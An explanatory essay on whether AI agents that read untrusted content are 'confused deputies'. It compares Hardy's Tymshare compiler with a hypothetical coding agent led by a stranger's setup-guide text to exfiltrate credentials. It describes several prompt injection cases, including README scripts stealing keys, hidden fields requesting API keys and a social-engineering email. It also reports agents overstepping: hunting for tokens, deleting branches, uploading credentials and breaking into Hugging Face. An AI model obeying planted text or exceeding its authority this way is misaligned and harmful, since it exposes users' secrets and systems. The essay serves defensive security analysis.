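# Are AI agents that read untrusted content confused deputies?

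## What is a confused deputy, and how does an AI agent come to resemble one?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has authority over files, accounts or networks and is led by someone without that authority to use it on their behalf. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, introduced the term in 1988 to explain how a user of a time-sharing computer had wiped out the operator's billing records without permission to touch them. The user gave the name of the billing file to a compiler, which had permission to write in that directory and wrote over the file.

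Security writers now apply the term "confused deputy" to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions such as reading files, running commands or sending requests. The clearest case is the coding agent, which works on a programmer's own machine. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that such an agent takes in code and web pages that any stranger may have written, and that it acts with its user's authority. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Whether the term fits depends on the details of both confused deputies and agents, and those of agents are less familiar.

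### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file. An ordinary program around the model does that, and developers call this program the harness. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, draws the line plainly in its documentation: Claude is the model, Claude Code is the harness, and the harness supplies file access, the loop, and the means to run shell commands. (A shell is the program that carries out typed commands. Through it one can start nearly any other program on the computer.)

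Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine:

1. The user types a request. The harness places it in a prompt, after material that the user did not type: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, which is a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example the tool is the shell and the command prints a file called README.md.
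3. The harness executes the call. Up to this point there has only been text.
4. The harness appends the result, here the contents of README.md, to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call, and one request can lead to hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code. The final message is often the least important result, because the user wanted the changed files.

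Codex builds each new prompt by adding to the end of the previous one. Bolin explains that this reduces cost because the provider can reuse earlier computation. As a side effect, a file that the agent opened in its third step is still part of the model's input in its thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

The harness keeps some record of where text came from. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool results have their own type. But besides what the user types, Codex gives the "user" role to a description of the working environment and a set of "user instructions" that it gathers from several sources. These labels indicate how much weight the model should give a passage, but they can't guarantee that it will do so, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data.

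### Ambient authority

Step 3 involves authority, which here means what a program can do to files, networks and accounts, whether or not it should. When a person starts a program, the operating system normally lets that program do whatever the person could do.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why a program usually gets the same file access as the user who started it. Most systems protect a file with an access control list, which records who may do what with it. Someone has to keep the names on these lists up to date, which is manageable for people but impractical for running programs, because they start and stop constantly. So the lists name user accounts, and the system maps each running program to the account of whoever started it. A card game and a tax program opened by the same person therefore have access to the same files.

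Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is `open()`, the function a Unix program calls to ask for a file. The program states which file it wants and whether it means to read or write, but it has no way to state which permission it is relying on. The system checks the account and grants or refuses the request. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself whenever someone with the right to pass walks up to it.

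People have lived with this for decades because a program's own code largely determines what it tries to access. A card game doesn't need to open anyone's tax return, and if it tries to, somebody programmed it to do so.

A coding agent works under the same arrangement. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as a process that can open shells, rewrite directory trees and make network connections under the operator's identity. Access to the folder where the user keeps private keys comes with the account, without anyone having to grant it to the agent. Makers of agents add limits such as sandboxes (limits that the operating system enforces on what a process can read, write, run or connect to), but these don't cover everything. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that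 the user has added from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

### Prompt injection

The other half of the problem got its name on 12 September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison proposed "prompt injection" for something Riley Goodside had shown the day before with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Goodside's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text was an instruction to write a taunt instead of translating. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

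Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, traced this to how developers were building products. They appended a stranger's text to their own instructions and sent the whole string to the model. A recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which answered any post about remote work, soon demonstrated the problem publicly when other users got it to post threats against the president. The incident embarrassed the startup, but the bot could do nothing except post text.

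For agents, prompt injection needs a narrower definition: text in untrusted content that causes the agent to do something the user did not ask for. Untrusted content is text or files that the agent reads while working and that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. The attacker is therefore not the user. Security people often call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks that the user types. David C illustrates it with a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant doesn't need an account on the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software feeds the CV to the model.

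Untrusted content enters the loop at step 4, when a tool's output becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next tool call. It can then affect the user's machine at step 3, when the harness executes that call.

### A failing test and a setup file

Suppose a programmer downloads a repository (a project's folder of code and documentation) maintained by people she has never met. One of the project's automated tests fails on her machine, and she asks her coding agent to fix the problem. A stranger has added a passage to the repository's setup guide claiming that setup requires sending a credentials file to an outside address. That file is in her home directory and holds the secret keys to her accounts. The agent can read the file and has network access.

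Here is how data and authority would move if the attack worked.

Her request enters the prompt. The model proposes reading the setup guide, which is sensible because an incomplete setup can make a test fail. The harness reads the guide using her authority, and the stranger's passage is now in the prompt along with her request. Suppose the model's next output treats the passage as part of the job and proposes a command that sends the credentials file to the address. The harness runs the command as a process under her account. The operating system lets the process read the file and open a network connection because her account may do both, and the file leaves the machine. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to a destination that its owner did not choose.

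The stranger only supplied a passage of text containing a file's location and an address, and never logged in or ran a program on her computer. The authority to read the file and send it was hers, and the operating system made each check correctly according to its own rules.

That account is hypothetical. Models often ignore such passages, and how often they follow them has to be measured. But the scenario is plausible, and researchers have built tests very close to it. In one scenario from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user has just cloned a data-processing project and asks the agent to follow its README step by step. The README leads to an installation script that reads login keys and cloud credentials from the home directory and sends them to an outside server under the pretext of "package verification". The attack counts as successful if the agent runs the script without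 reviewing its code. That user did tell the agent to follow the README, while the programmer with the failing test asked for nothing of the kind, so hers is the clearer case for asking whose instruction the agent carried out.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) comes closer still, because the harmful instruction is in the installation document itself. Unlike the simple example, it also covers links in READMEs. Agents follow them, so the stranger's passage need not be in the repository at all. In the University of Texas at Austin course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, the user asks for a review of a proposed code change, and a comment inside the change contains a request to AI reviewers for an upload that includes a private key.

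### Hardy's compiler

The original confused deputy was a more ordinary program. *The Confused Deputy* contains what Hardy, who wrote it, calls a nearly true story, with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years before the paper was published, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The operating system there protected files much as Unix did.

Tymshare kept a compiler called FORT in a directory called SYSX. A compiler translates source code into a form that the machine can run. Users started FORT by typing a command, and they could add the name of a file to receive debugging output.

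Tymshare's staff also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX named STAT. The compiler needed permission to write there, which ordinary users did not have. The staff gave it a home files license, which let a program write files in the directory where it was stored.

SYSX also held BILL, a file containing the company's billing information. A user who had learned the file's name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for his debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files license and BILL was in the compiler's home directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, and his analysis does not depend on it.

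He then looks for the faulty line of code and fails to find one. The compiler was right to let users send debugging output outside their own directories, because they had good reasons to do so. The programmers could not have made it refuse names in SYSX, because the name SYSX did not exist when they wrote that part of the compiler, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing to write to BILL would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files, and a compiler with a list of forbidden names would need a new version every time somebody created another sensitive file.

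The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when first written, but became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its license, even though nobody had changed the code. To catch the mistake, whoever granted the license would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even with a complete list, it is not clear what that person should have done.

Each time Tymshare added a clause to the operating system's rules that let programs open files in new situations, programs that had been secure became insecure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

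### Authority from two sources

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". The user lent the compiler his own authority by starting it, which Hardy notes is also what makes Trojan horses possible. The compiler needed that authority to write the user's debugging output, and it needed its home files license to write its statistics. But a request to open a file could specify only the file's name, not which authority the request relied on, so even a careful programmer could not have made the compiler specify it.

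It helps to write the rule down. Let U(*f*) mean that the user may write file *f*, and H(*f*) that *f* lies in the compiler's home directory. Stripped of its other clauses, the system's test for any write by the compiler was

U(*f*) or H(*f*).

The right test is U(*f*) alone for debugging output and H(*f*) alone for statistics. The bug is that the system tests "U(*f*) or H(*f*)" for both. When the debugging output is directed to BILL, U is false and H is true, so the combined test passes where U(*f*) alone would have failed. This is an example of ambient authority, in which the system allows a request if any permission the program holds would justify it.

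Miller and colleagues build their definitions on this. They define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from more than one source, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. In their shortened version of the compiler story, the compiler has write access to BILL because it records the billing itself. They acknowledge the change in a footnote and consider it immaterial to the confused deputy problem. They are right about that, but their version leaves out that Hardy's compiler had no use for BILL and could write there only because its license covered a whole directory when it needed a single file.

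One obvious repair is to license the compiler to write only to STAT, which would protect BILL. But Hardy notes in a parenthesis that any solution without capabilities needs to protect STAT too. Under the narrower license, a user can still give STAT as the name of his debugging file. He has no right to write there, but the compiler does, so the "or" allows the request and the statistics are lost. The smaller license limits the damage but doesn't remove the confusion, because the compiler still has a permission the user lacks and cannot indicate to the system on whose behalf it is making a request.

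### Switching hats

Tymshare's own repair addressed the "or" directly. The company added a system call, a request that a program can make to the operating system, that let the compiler "switch hats" and choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. The compiler would switch to the user's authority before writing debugging output, so a request to open BILL would depend on U alone and fail, as it should.

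The repair was sound for this one compiler, but Hardy gives three reasons why it did not work as a general solution. Some of the company's applications needed more than two authorities. Programs also had authority over things other than files, and those kinds of authority had their own mechanisms. Finally, the changes were not confined to one part of the system. A print service (not Hardy's example) might need three authorities to read a customer's document, write to an accounting log that the customer must not touch, and drive a printer that belongs to another department. The printer authority does not involve files, and the programmer must pick the right authority for each operation.

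Miller and colleagues argue more abstractly that a program that can select its authorities may avoid confusion but isn't guaranteed to, since it may simply try each authority until one works, which leaves it as open to confusion as before. Even with the hats, the name of the file and the permission to write it still reached the operating system separately. The user supplied the string "BILL", the permission came from somewhere else, and the compiler had to match the two correctly.

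### Naming a file and having permission to use it

Hardy's answer is the capability: an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. (AI researchers use the same word for what a model can do. Here it has only Hardy's meaning.)

In a capability system, the staff give the compiler a capability to STAT when they install it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to one of his own files instead of a file name. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. It needs no file names, and the system doesn't separately check who may write where, because holding a capability is the permission. To overwrite BILL, a user would have to pass the compiler a capability to BILL, which he doesn't have and can't get just by knowing the file's name.

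This depends on capabilities being unforgeable. A name is a string that anyone can type. In KeyKOS, the capability-based operating system that Hardy's later employer built, the core keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot create one by writing the right characters. It must receive the capability from a program that already holds it.

Unix has something close to this in the file descriptor, the handle that a program receives once a file is open. When a user redirects a command's output to a file, the shell opens the file and passes the handle to the command, which writes to it without receiving or choosing the file's name. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. Unix therefore supports both the safe pattern and the unsafe one, but most programs accept file names as text and so use the unsafe one.

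Miller and colleagues write that if nobody can name a resource without also holding the permission to use it, the common kind of confused deputy problem, in which a malicious party designates a resource that it may not access, "simply cannot occur". They don't claim that this makes the compiler foolproof. Its programmers could still mix up the two references and write the debugging output into STAT, and no security model keeps people from writing bad programs. But that mistake would be a bug at a line of the compiler that someone could find and correct, whereas Hardy had looked for such a line and found none.

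When Hardy published the paper, he had a stake in capability systems as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, and he mentions its patents. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than the systems they replaced and performed excellently, but he gives no figures. The industry did not follow him. In 2003, Miller and colleagues examined the file systems of Unix and Windows NT and found that in both, a program names a file separately from the authority to use it, and exercises that authority without selecting it. Coding agents run on the descendants of those systems. The split between names and permissions has also reappeared in the rules that people now write for agents. Commey observes that these rules are written in terms of names, because models emit names and humans can read them, while the operating system acts on whatever the name resolves to. A rule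 that forbids reading a secrets file called `.env` does not, taken literally, forbid reading `config.txt`, even if `config.txt` is a link to the same file.

### The agent beside the compiler

The passage in the setup guide works much as the string "BILL" did. In both cases, someone without authority over a file supplies its name, a program with authority over the file acts on the name, and the operating system allows the request. David C describes confused deputy vulnerabilities as typically involving a privileged component that makes a privileged request for a less-privileged attacker, and the failing-test example fits that description. One difference is that the person who ran the program at Tymshare was misusing it, while the person who runs it here is the victim and loses her keys.

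Hegelich and colleagues apply to AI agents Hardy's remark that the compiler "serves two masters". They identify the agent's masters as the human who installed it and whichever outside document or tool description it retrieved last. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on permissions for agents, notes that the person who requests a task, the system that chooses the action, the running program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Knowing which credential an action used therefore settles little without also knowing whose authority the agent exercised, and for what task.

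In the case of the programmer and her failing test, the authority was clearly hers throughout. Any log on her machine would show her account reading the file and sending it. It is harder to say whose request the agent was serving when it used that authority. She asked it to repair a test and a stranger asked it to send the credentials, but both requests reached the model in one prompt, and the harness carried out both with the same tools under the same account.

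## Is "confused deputy" the right description of such an agent?

The programmer with the failing test was allowed to read her own credentials file, but the stranger who wrote the passage in the setup guide was not. Whether her agent counts as a confused deputy depends on whose permissions the definition refers to, and researchers who apply the term to AI agents have not agreed on that. The choice matters in practice because a check that stops one kind of confused deputy can miss the other.

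### When the person asking lacks permission

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the stricter definition. They draw permissions as a graph. Its points are users, files, databases, websites and the agent itself, and R is the set of permitted connections between them, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ R means that *a* may access or influence *b*. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user starts a task, the agent accesses some target in the course of it, and

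(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

Their example is an employee who asks a company's assistant to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, because it does administrative work there. If the assistant runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

The Tymshare compiler fits this definition. The user who named BILL as his debugging file could not write to that file, but the compiler could, so U was false and H was true in the notation used for that episode. In both stories, the person who runs the program is also the one who oversteps.

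The failing-test example does not fit the definition of a confused deputy. The credentials file belongs to the programmer, so (programmer, credentials) ∈ R and the first condition fails. Siu and colleagues would put her case under indirect prompt injection, which they define separately. That definition requires that an instruction that led to the action came from an unauthenticated source and that the action is judged not to serve the user's task (H_a = 0). The setup guide meets both conditions, since the stranger never logged in to anything and sending away the programmer's keys does not help fix the test.

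The second condition is there because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's text. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, and so do the legitimate steps in the setup guide.

Siu and colleagues' framework has different names for two cases that break the same rule. They say that a confused deputy violates "source authorization", the property that an agent carries out instructions only from authorized sources. But the salary request passes their test for that property, because the employee has logged in. It breaks their rule against sending information where R has no connection, since the salaries go to someone who isn't allowed to see them. The programmer's case breaks that rule too, because the keys also go to someone who isn't allowed to see them.

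### Meta's account recovery tool

A real case of the narrow kind occurred in the spring of 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to an email address. The system was supposed to verify that the address matched the one on the account, but it didn't do so properly, so people who gave their own address received links for other people's accounts. They could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

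The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach affected 20,225 people in total, occurred on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Some of those people may have lost nothing. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords.

The person asking had no right to reset the account, but the tool had the power to do it, so the permissions match the narrow definition. The fit is imperfect because Siu and colleagues assume an authenticated user, and here nobody had checked who the user was.

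It is less clear that anyone confused the model. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, cites security experts who say that attackers persuaded the chatbot and who class the weakness as prompt injection. Meta writes that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. Meta has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug, but its explanation is specific. If it is right, the attackers only had to ask, without tricking the chatbot, and a plain web form with the same missing comparison would have given away the same accounts.

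Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* uses the case to argue that authorization cannot be left to the model, because the attacker controls the conversation. Its remedy, illustrated in a few lines of code, is a function that checks that the logged-in user owns the account before changing its recovery address. The function takes the user's identity from the login, which chat messages cannot change.

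Suppose the programmer's harness ran the same check. The check would pass because the session and the credentials file are both hers, and the file would leave the machine.

### When the author of the text lacks permission

Other researchers define the term so that it covers her. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, describe an agent with legitimate authority over tools and the network, which web content, a less-privileged source, manipulates into misusing that authority. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, speak of a process that holds the user's authority and that untrusted input induces to use it. David C's description of a privileged component and a less-privileged attacker belongs here too. None of them writes a formula, but it is easy to get one by putting the author of the text where Siu and colleagues have the user:

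(author, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R,

with the further condition that the author's text led the agent to the target. The stranger may not read the credentials, the agent may, and the stranger's passage is what led the agent to send them. The broad definition holds.

| Case | Target | Who started the program, and may they access the target? | Who wrote the decisive text, and may they access the target? | Narrow | Broad |
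|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare compiler | Billing file | The user: no | The same user: no | Yes | Yes |
| Salary request | Personnel database | The employee: no | The same employee: no | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's support tool | Someone else's account | The requester: no | The same requester: no | Yes, apart from the login | Yes |
| Failing test | Credentials file | The programmer: yes | The stranger: no | No | Yes |

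The broad definition includes the narrow one, since a person who types a request is its author, but it is harder to apply. Applying the narrow definition only requires looking up two permissions, whereas the broad one requires establishing which text caused the action. Siu and colleagues call this instruction attribution and treat it as an open problem, because the available methods, which trace a model's attention or estimate each input's influence, give only coarse answers. In the failing test, a human investigator could identify the source without these methods, because the outside address appears only in the guide. This would be much harder if the passage had only made the agent more likely to do something it might have done anyway.

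### One authority and two requests

Li and colleagues go further and call indirect prompt injection the confused deputy "in the original sense", which isn't quite right. Hardy attributes the compiler's confusion to its two sources of authority, and Miller and colleagues include this feature in their definition of a deputy. In this story, the agent's only source of authority is the programmer. The stranger made a request but gave the agent no permissions that it could confuse with hers.

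Tymshare's hat-switching repair, which would have protected the billing records, would not protect the programmer's keys. Suppose the agent, like the repaired compiler, had to declare whose authority it was using before it opened the credentials file, and it named the programmer's. As far as the operating system could tell, the declaration would be accurate, so the system would check her permissions and open the file. To protect her keys, the agent would need a separate authority for the stranger, with only the stranger's permissions, and a reliable way of knowing when to use it.

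Lan and colleagues notice a related difference, which concerns the principal, the party on whose behalf a program acts. In traditional confused deputy cases, they write, it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, while in their cases it is unclear what the principal intended. In their experiments, the user asks an agent to summarize a web page. The software around the model automatically fetches a preview, and the attack is in a description field that the user never sees. In one sample, the field contains the claim that the agent must first verify connectivity by sending a request that contains the user's API key (a secret code that gives access to an online service). This claim misstates what the user's task requires, but it doesn't include an instruction to stop working for the user.

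The stranger's passage in the setup guide can lead an agent to misunderstand what the user wants, since it presents the upload as a step in setup. But in his original attack, Goodside told GPT-3 to drop the translation and write a taunt, and obeying that is hard to describe as a misunderstanding. With current methods, nobody can inspect a model and determine whether it misunderstood the user in a given run.

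Still, the point about intent limits what tracking sources can achieve. The programmer wanted her agent to follow some of the guide's instructions and not others, but all of them came, or appeared to come, from the same people. An instruction's source therefore isn't enough to determine whether to follow it. Something also has to judge whether the action serves her task.

That judgment is hard to define, even formally. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that orders ingredients from a recipe page, and a line on the page says to use the payment method ending in 9876. Paying for ingredients serves the task, so H_a = 1. They still reasonably call following that line a violation, because only the user should choose the card. But their combined formula for a secure action allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would let the recipe page choose the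 card.

### Whether anyone can cure the confusion

Meta's bug could be fixed, and Meta promised to fix it. David C accepts the confused deputy comparison but argues that, while a classical confused deputy can be fixed, prompt injection cannot, because a language model is "inherently confusable". A model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the text so far, he says, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or they can mark passages as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. For the same reason, he thinks the more common comparison, with SQL injection, is dangerous.

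Several design rules follow from David C's position. Developers should assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the programmer's agent, this means a shell under her account. Developers should then use safeguards that don't involve a language model to limit what the system can do. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the programmer's agent would have only the stranger's privileges once it opened the stranger's file. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

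The argument from next tokens supports less than the word "inherently" suggests. It shows that current models come without a guarantee, but not how often an attack on a particular model succeeds. David C also argues in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere makes the weaker claim that it is very possible that attacks may never be totally mitigated. The confusion he describes is also limited to the model. If the operating system keeps the agent away from the credentials file, a passage in a setup guide can't get the file out, however badly the model misreads it.

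His contrast also makes classical confused deputies sound a little easier to fix than they are. Single cases like Meta's have simple fixes, but capabilities, the general cure Hardy proposed, never became the normal way to open a file. Tymshare's own patch let a program switch between two sets of permissions, and some programs soon needed more than two.

### The Trojan horse

A program that uses the authority of the user who runs it against that user's wishes has its own name, the Trojan horse. An example is a game that secretly copies its player's tax returns. Hardy calls the Trojan horse "the companion problem" in systems built on access lists.

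A Trojan horse describes the permissions in the failing test better than the compiler does. Only one person's authority is involved. She lent it to the program by starting it, and the program used it against her. The comparison also explains why the ownership check and the hat-switching repair fail. Both check that the user has the right to do something, and with a Trojan horse she always does.

The coding agent differs from a Trojan horse because nobody built it to do harm. It might repair a hundred tests without incident before it opens a setup guide containing instructions to steal keys. The guide itself is somewhat like a Trojan horse, with the agent as the machine that runs it. A README used to have no effect unless a reader decided to type in its commands, but with an agent that has a shell, a paragraph of English can behave like a program. The comparison is still imperfect, because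 a program runs as written while a model may ignore the paragraph, and the programmer never chose to run the guide the way a player chooses to run a game.

Taking this description seriously means no longer giving each program all of the user's authority. In a capability system, the programmer could give the agent only her project folder, and the credentials file would be out of reach. Hardy says that KeyKOS had facilities both to aid deputies and to defeat Trojan horses. This remedy is weaker when the task requires the secret. To deploy her project to a cloud server, the agent must be able to use her keys and the network, and a stranger's text could then misdirect authority that she gave it on purpose.

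### Social engineering

Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over access or money, for instance by posing as an employee on a call to a help desk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering and no longer look like simple commands to override a prompt.

Its example is an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email opens with a pleasantry, mentions a meeting last Thursday, and lists plausible tasks about a staff restructuring. Further down, it says the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve and process employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit a name and address to an outside system for "compliance validation". In OpenAI's testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request, which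 told the assistant to read every source related to the new employee process and so led it to the email.

A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will find little in such a message. OpenAI argues that recognizing it is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. The company compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with members of the public, some of whom lie. A sensible employer gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed anyway, so it also caps refunds in the payment system. For ChatGPT, OpenAI built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

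An earlier OpenAI post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading because phishing exploits human inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. It says people can learn to spot scams, but only the company can repair the model, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users or at least makes the flaw sound acceptable.

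The objection is half right. The weakness is technical, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI advised users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, which leaves them some of the work. But in OpenAI's comparison, the agent falls for the scam rather than the user, and OpenAI trains the agent. The March 2026 post, which came after The Decoder's criticism, puts most of the burden on the system's designers. Developers can limit what an agent is able to do without waiting for a perfect model, just as employers cap refunds without waiting for employees to stop being gullible.

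"Social engineering" and "confused deputy" can also both describe the same attack. "Social engineering" describes how the attacker gets the agent to act, while "confused deputy" describes whose permissions the attack uses. The Tymshare user deceived nobody, since he typed a file name into a field meant for file names. The stranger in the failing test lied about what setup requires, and the lie worked because the agent held permissions that he lacked, so both descriptions apply to his attack.

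### The model as a hostile component

A more pessimistic approach is to assume that an attacker may already control the model's output, regardless of how the model goes wrong. Security engineers have long treated parsers this way. A parser turns raw input into something a program can use, and an attacker can sometimes take it over with a malformed file. Browser makers therefore run the code that interprets web pages in processes with few privileges, even without evidence that a particular page is malicious. A model that turns strangers' text into tool calls is in a similar position.

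Li and colleagues reach this view by comparing coding agents with operating systems. They write that operating system designers assume a running program may be hostile, whereas agent developers have treated the model as a cooperative component. They describe prompt injection as control-flow hijacking because whoever supplies the text can change what the agent does next. "Ring 0" in their title refers to the processor's most privileged mode. The term is an exaggeration, since an agent normally has its user's authority, not the operating system's.

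Their remedy is a reference monitor, an old idea in computer security. It checks every access, the programs under it can't avoid or alter it, and it is simple enough for someone to verify. A rule in the prompt meets none of these conditions. The model may not follow it, the attacker's text sits in the same input and can contradict it, and nobody can verify how a neural network will respond to it. So the check has to be outside the model. But placing it there isn't enough, as Li and colleagues found when they tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all three, the checks on file paths were in individual tools, and an agent could use the shell to make a write that the file tool had refused.

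With this approach, the defender doesn't have to answer two difficult questions: which text caused an action, and whether the model misinterpreted its user's intent or began pursuing the attacker's goals. It shares David C's assumption that the attacker has direct access to the tools, but it doesn't depend on whether models can improve.

"Hostile" is plainly a false description of the agent most of the time. The programmer uses the agent because its output is usually what she wants, and a hostile one would be useless to her. Assuming hostility also helps least with the actions she has to allow. She wants the agent to edit her code, and a hostile agent could add a back door to the function it repairs. A monitor that checks file paths would allow the edit, because a permitted program is writing to a permitted file.

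### Harm without a stranger

All of these descriptions except the last start from somebody who wants to misuse the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which presents a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, lists four causes of dangerous actions:

1. Overeager behavior. The agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a credential that it happened to find.
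2. Honest mistakes. The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, and takes a shared resource for one that exists only for tests.
3. Prompt injection. Planted text redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
4. A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says that it doesn't currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

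Only prompt injection needs an outside party. The failing test example can easily be rewritten without one. Suppose the test fails because it cannot log in to some service. The agent searches the programmer's home directory for anything that might work, finds the credentials file, and sends the keys to the service. Anthropic describes a case much like the first half of this, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

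In the rewritten story, the agent opens the same file under the same account. The narrow definition of a confused deputy doesn't apply because the programmer is allowed to read her own file, and the broad one doesn't apply because no outside author is involved. "Trojan horse" fits better, at least literally, because a program has used her authority against her wishes. But nobody intended it to, so the term would wrongly imply a culprit.

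The confused deputy framing does not explain some significant incidents. Anthropic names three from its internal log and attributes them all to overeagerness: agents deleted branches in a remote repository, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. These examples are weak evidence of how common overeagerness is compared with other causes, because the log covers the company's internal experience, where hostile text is probably rare, and Anthropic gives no counts. The framing also does not explain a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

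The causes can also be hard to tell apart. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that should only order ingredients but puts a new skillet in the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand. They class this as the agent drifting from its task because no outside source commanded the purchase. If the recipe's author had written the recommendation hoping that shopping agents would act on it, the same words and purchase would look much more like an injection. Siu and colleagues concede that their framework treats a text as either an instruction or not, even though influence comes in degrees.

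Checking where an instruction came from can catch only the third cause, because the other three involve no stranger's instruction. Checking the action itself can apply to all four. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file with instructions to post a project's secrets to a web address "for validation", and then tries to do so. The user never asked for the secrets to be sent anywhere, which is reason enough to block the request without seeing the file. The same reason would hold if the agent had come up with the idea by itself.

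## How does the threat differ from the one ordinary software faces?

The usual security advice would not have protected the programmer with the failing test. Even if she had installed her agent directly from its maker, kept it up to date and scanned the repository for malware, the passage in the setup guide would still have reached the model. That advice comes from decades of experience with conventional software and depends on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

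### What people assume about a program

People normally assume that a program's code determines what it does. A spreadsheet program may open thousands of files, but its makers chose the operations it can perform on them, and a reviewer could list those operations by reading the code. Interpreters and document macros have always been exceptions, because they run instructions that arrive in a file. An agent is similar. A reviewer who read every line of its harness would learn that it can run shell commands, but not which ones it will run, because that depends partly on text the model has just received.

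If code determines behavior, a data file can do harm only through a flaw in the program that opens it. A photograph can't delete anything unless the photo viewer has a bug, and an attacker must find that bug and build a file to exploit it. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that traditional vulnerabilities normally stem from improper validation of inputs, whereas inputs to a language model are unstructured, which makes them very hard to validate. To misuse an agent, an attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, even if the harness has no bugs.

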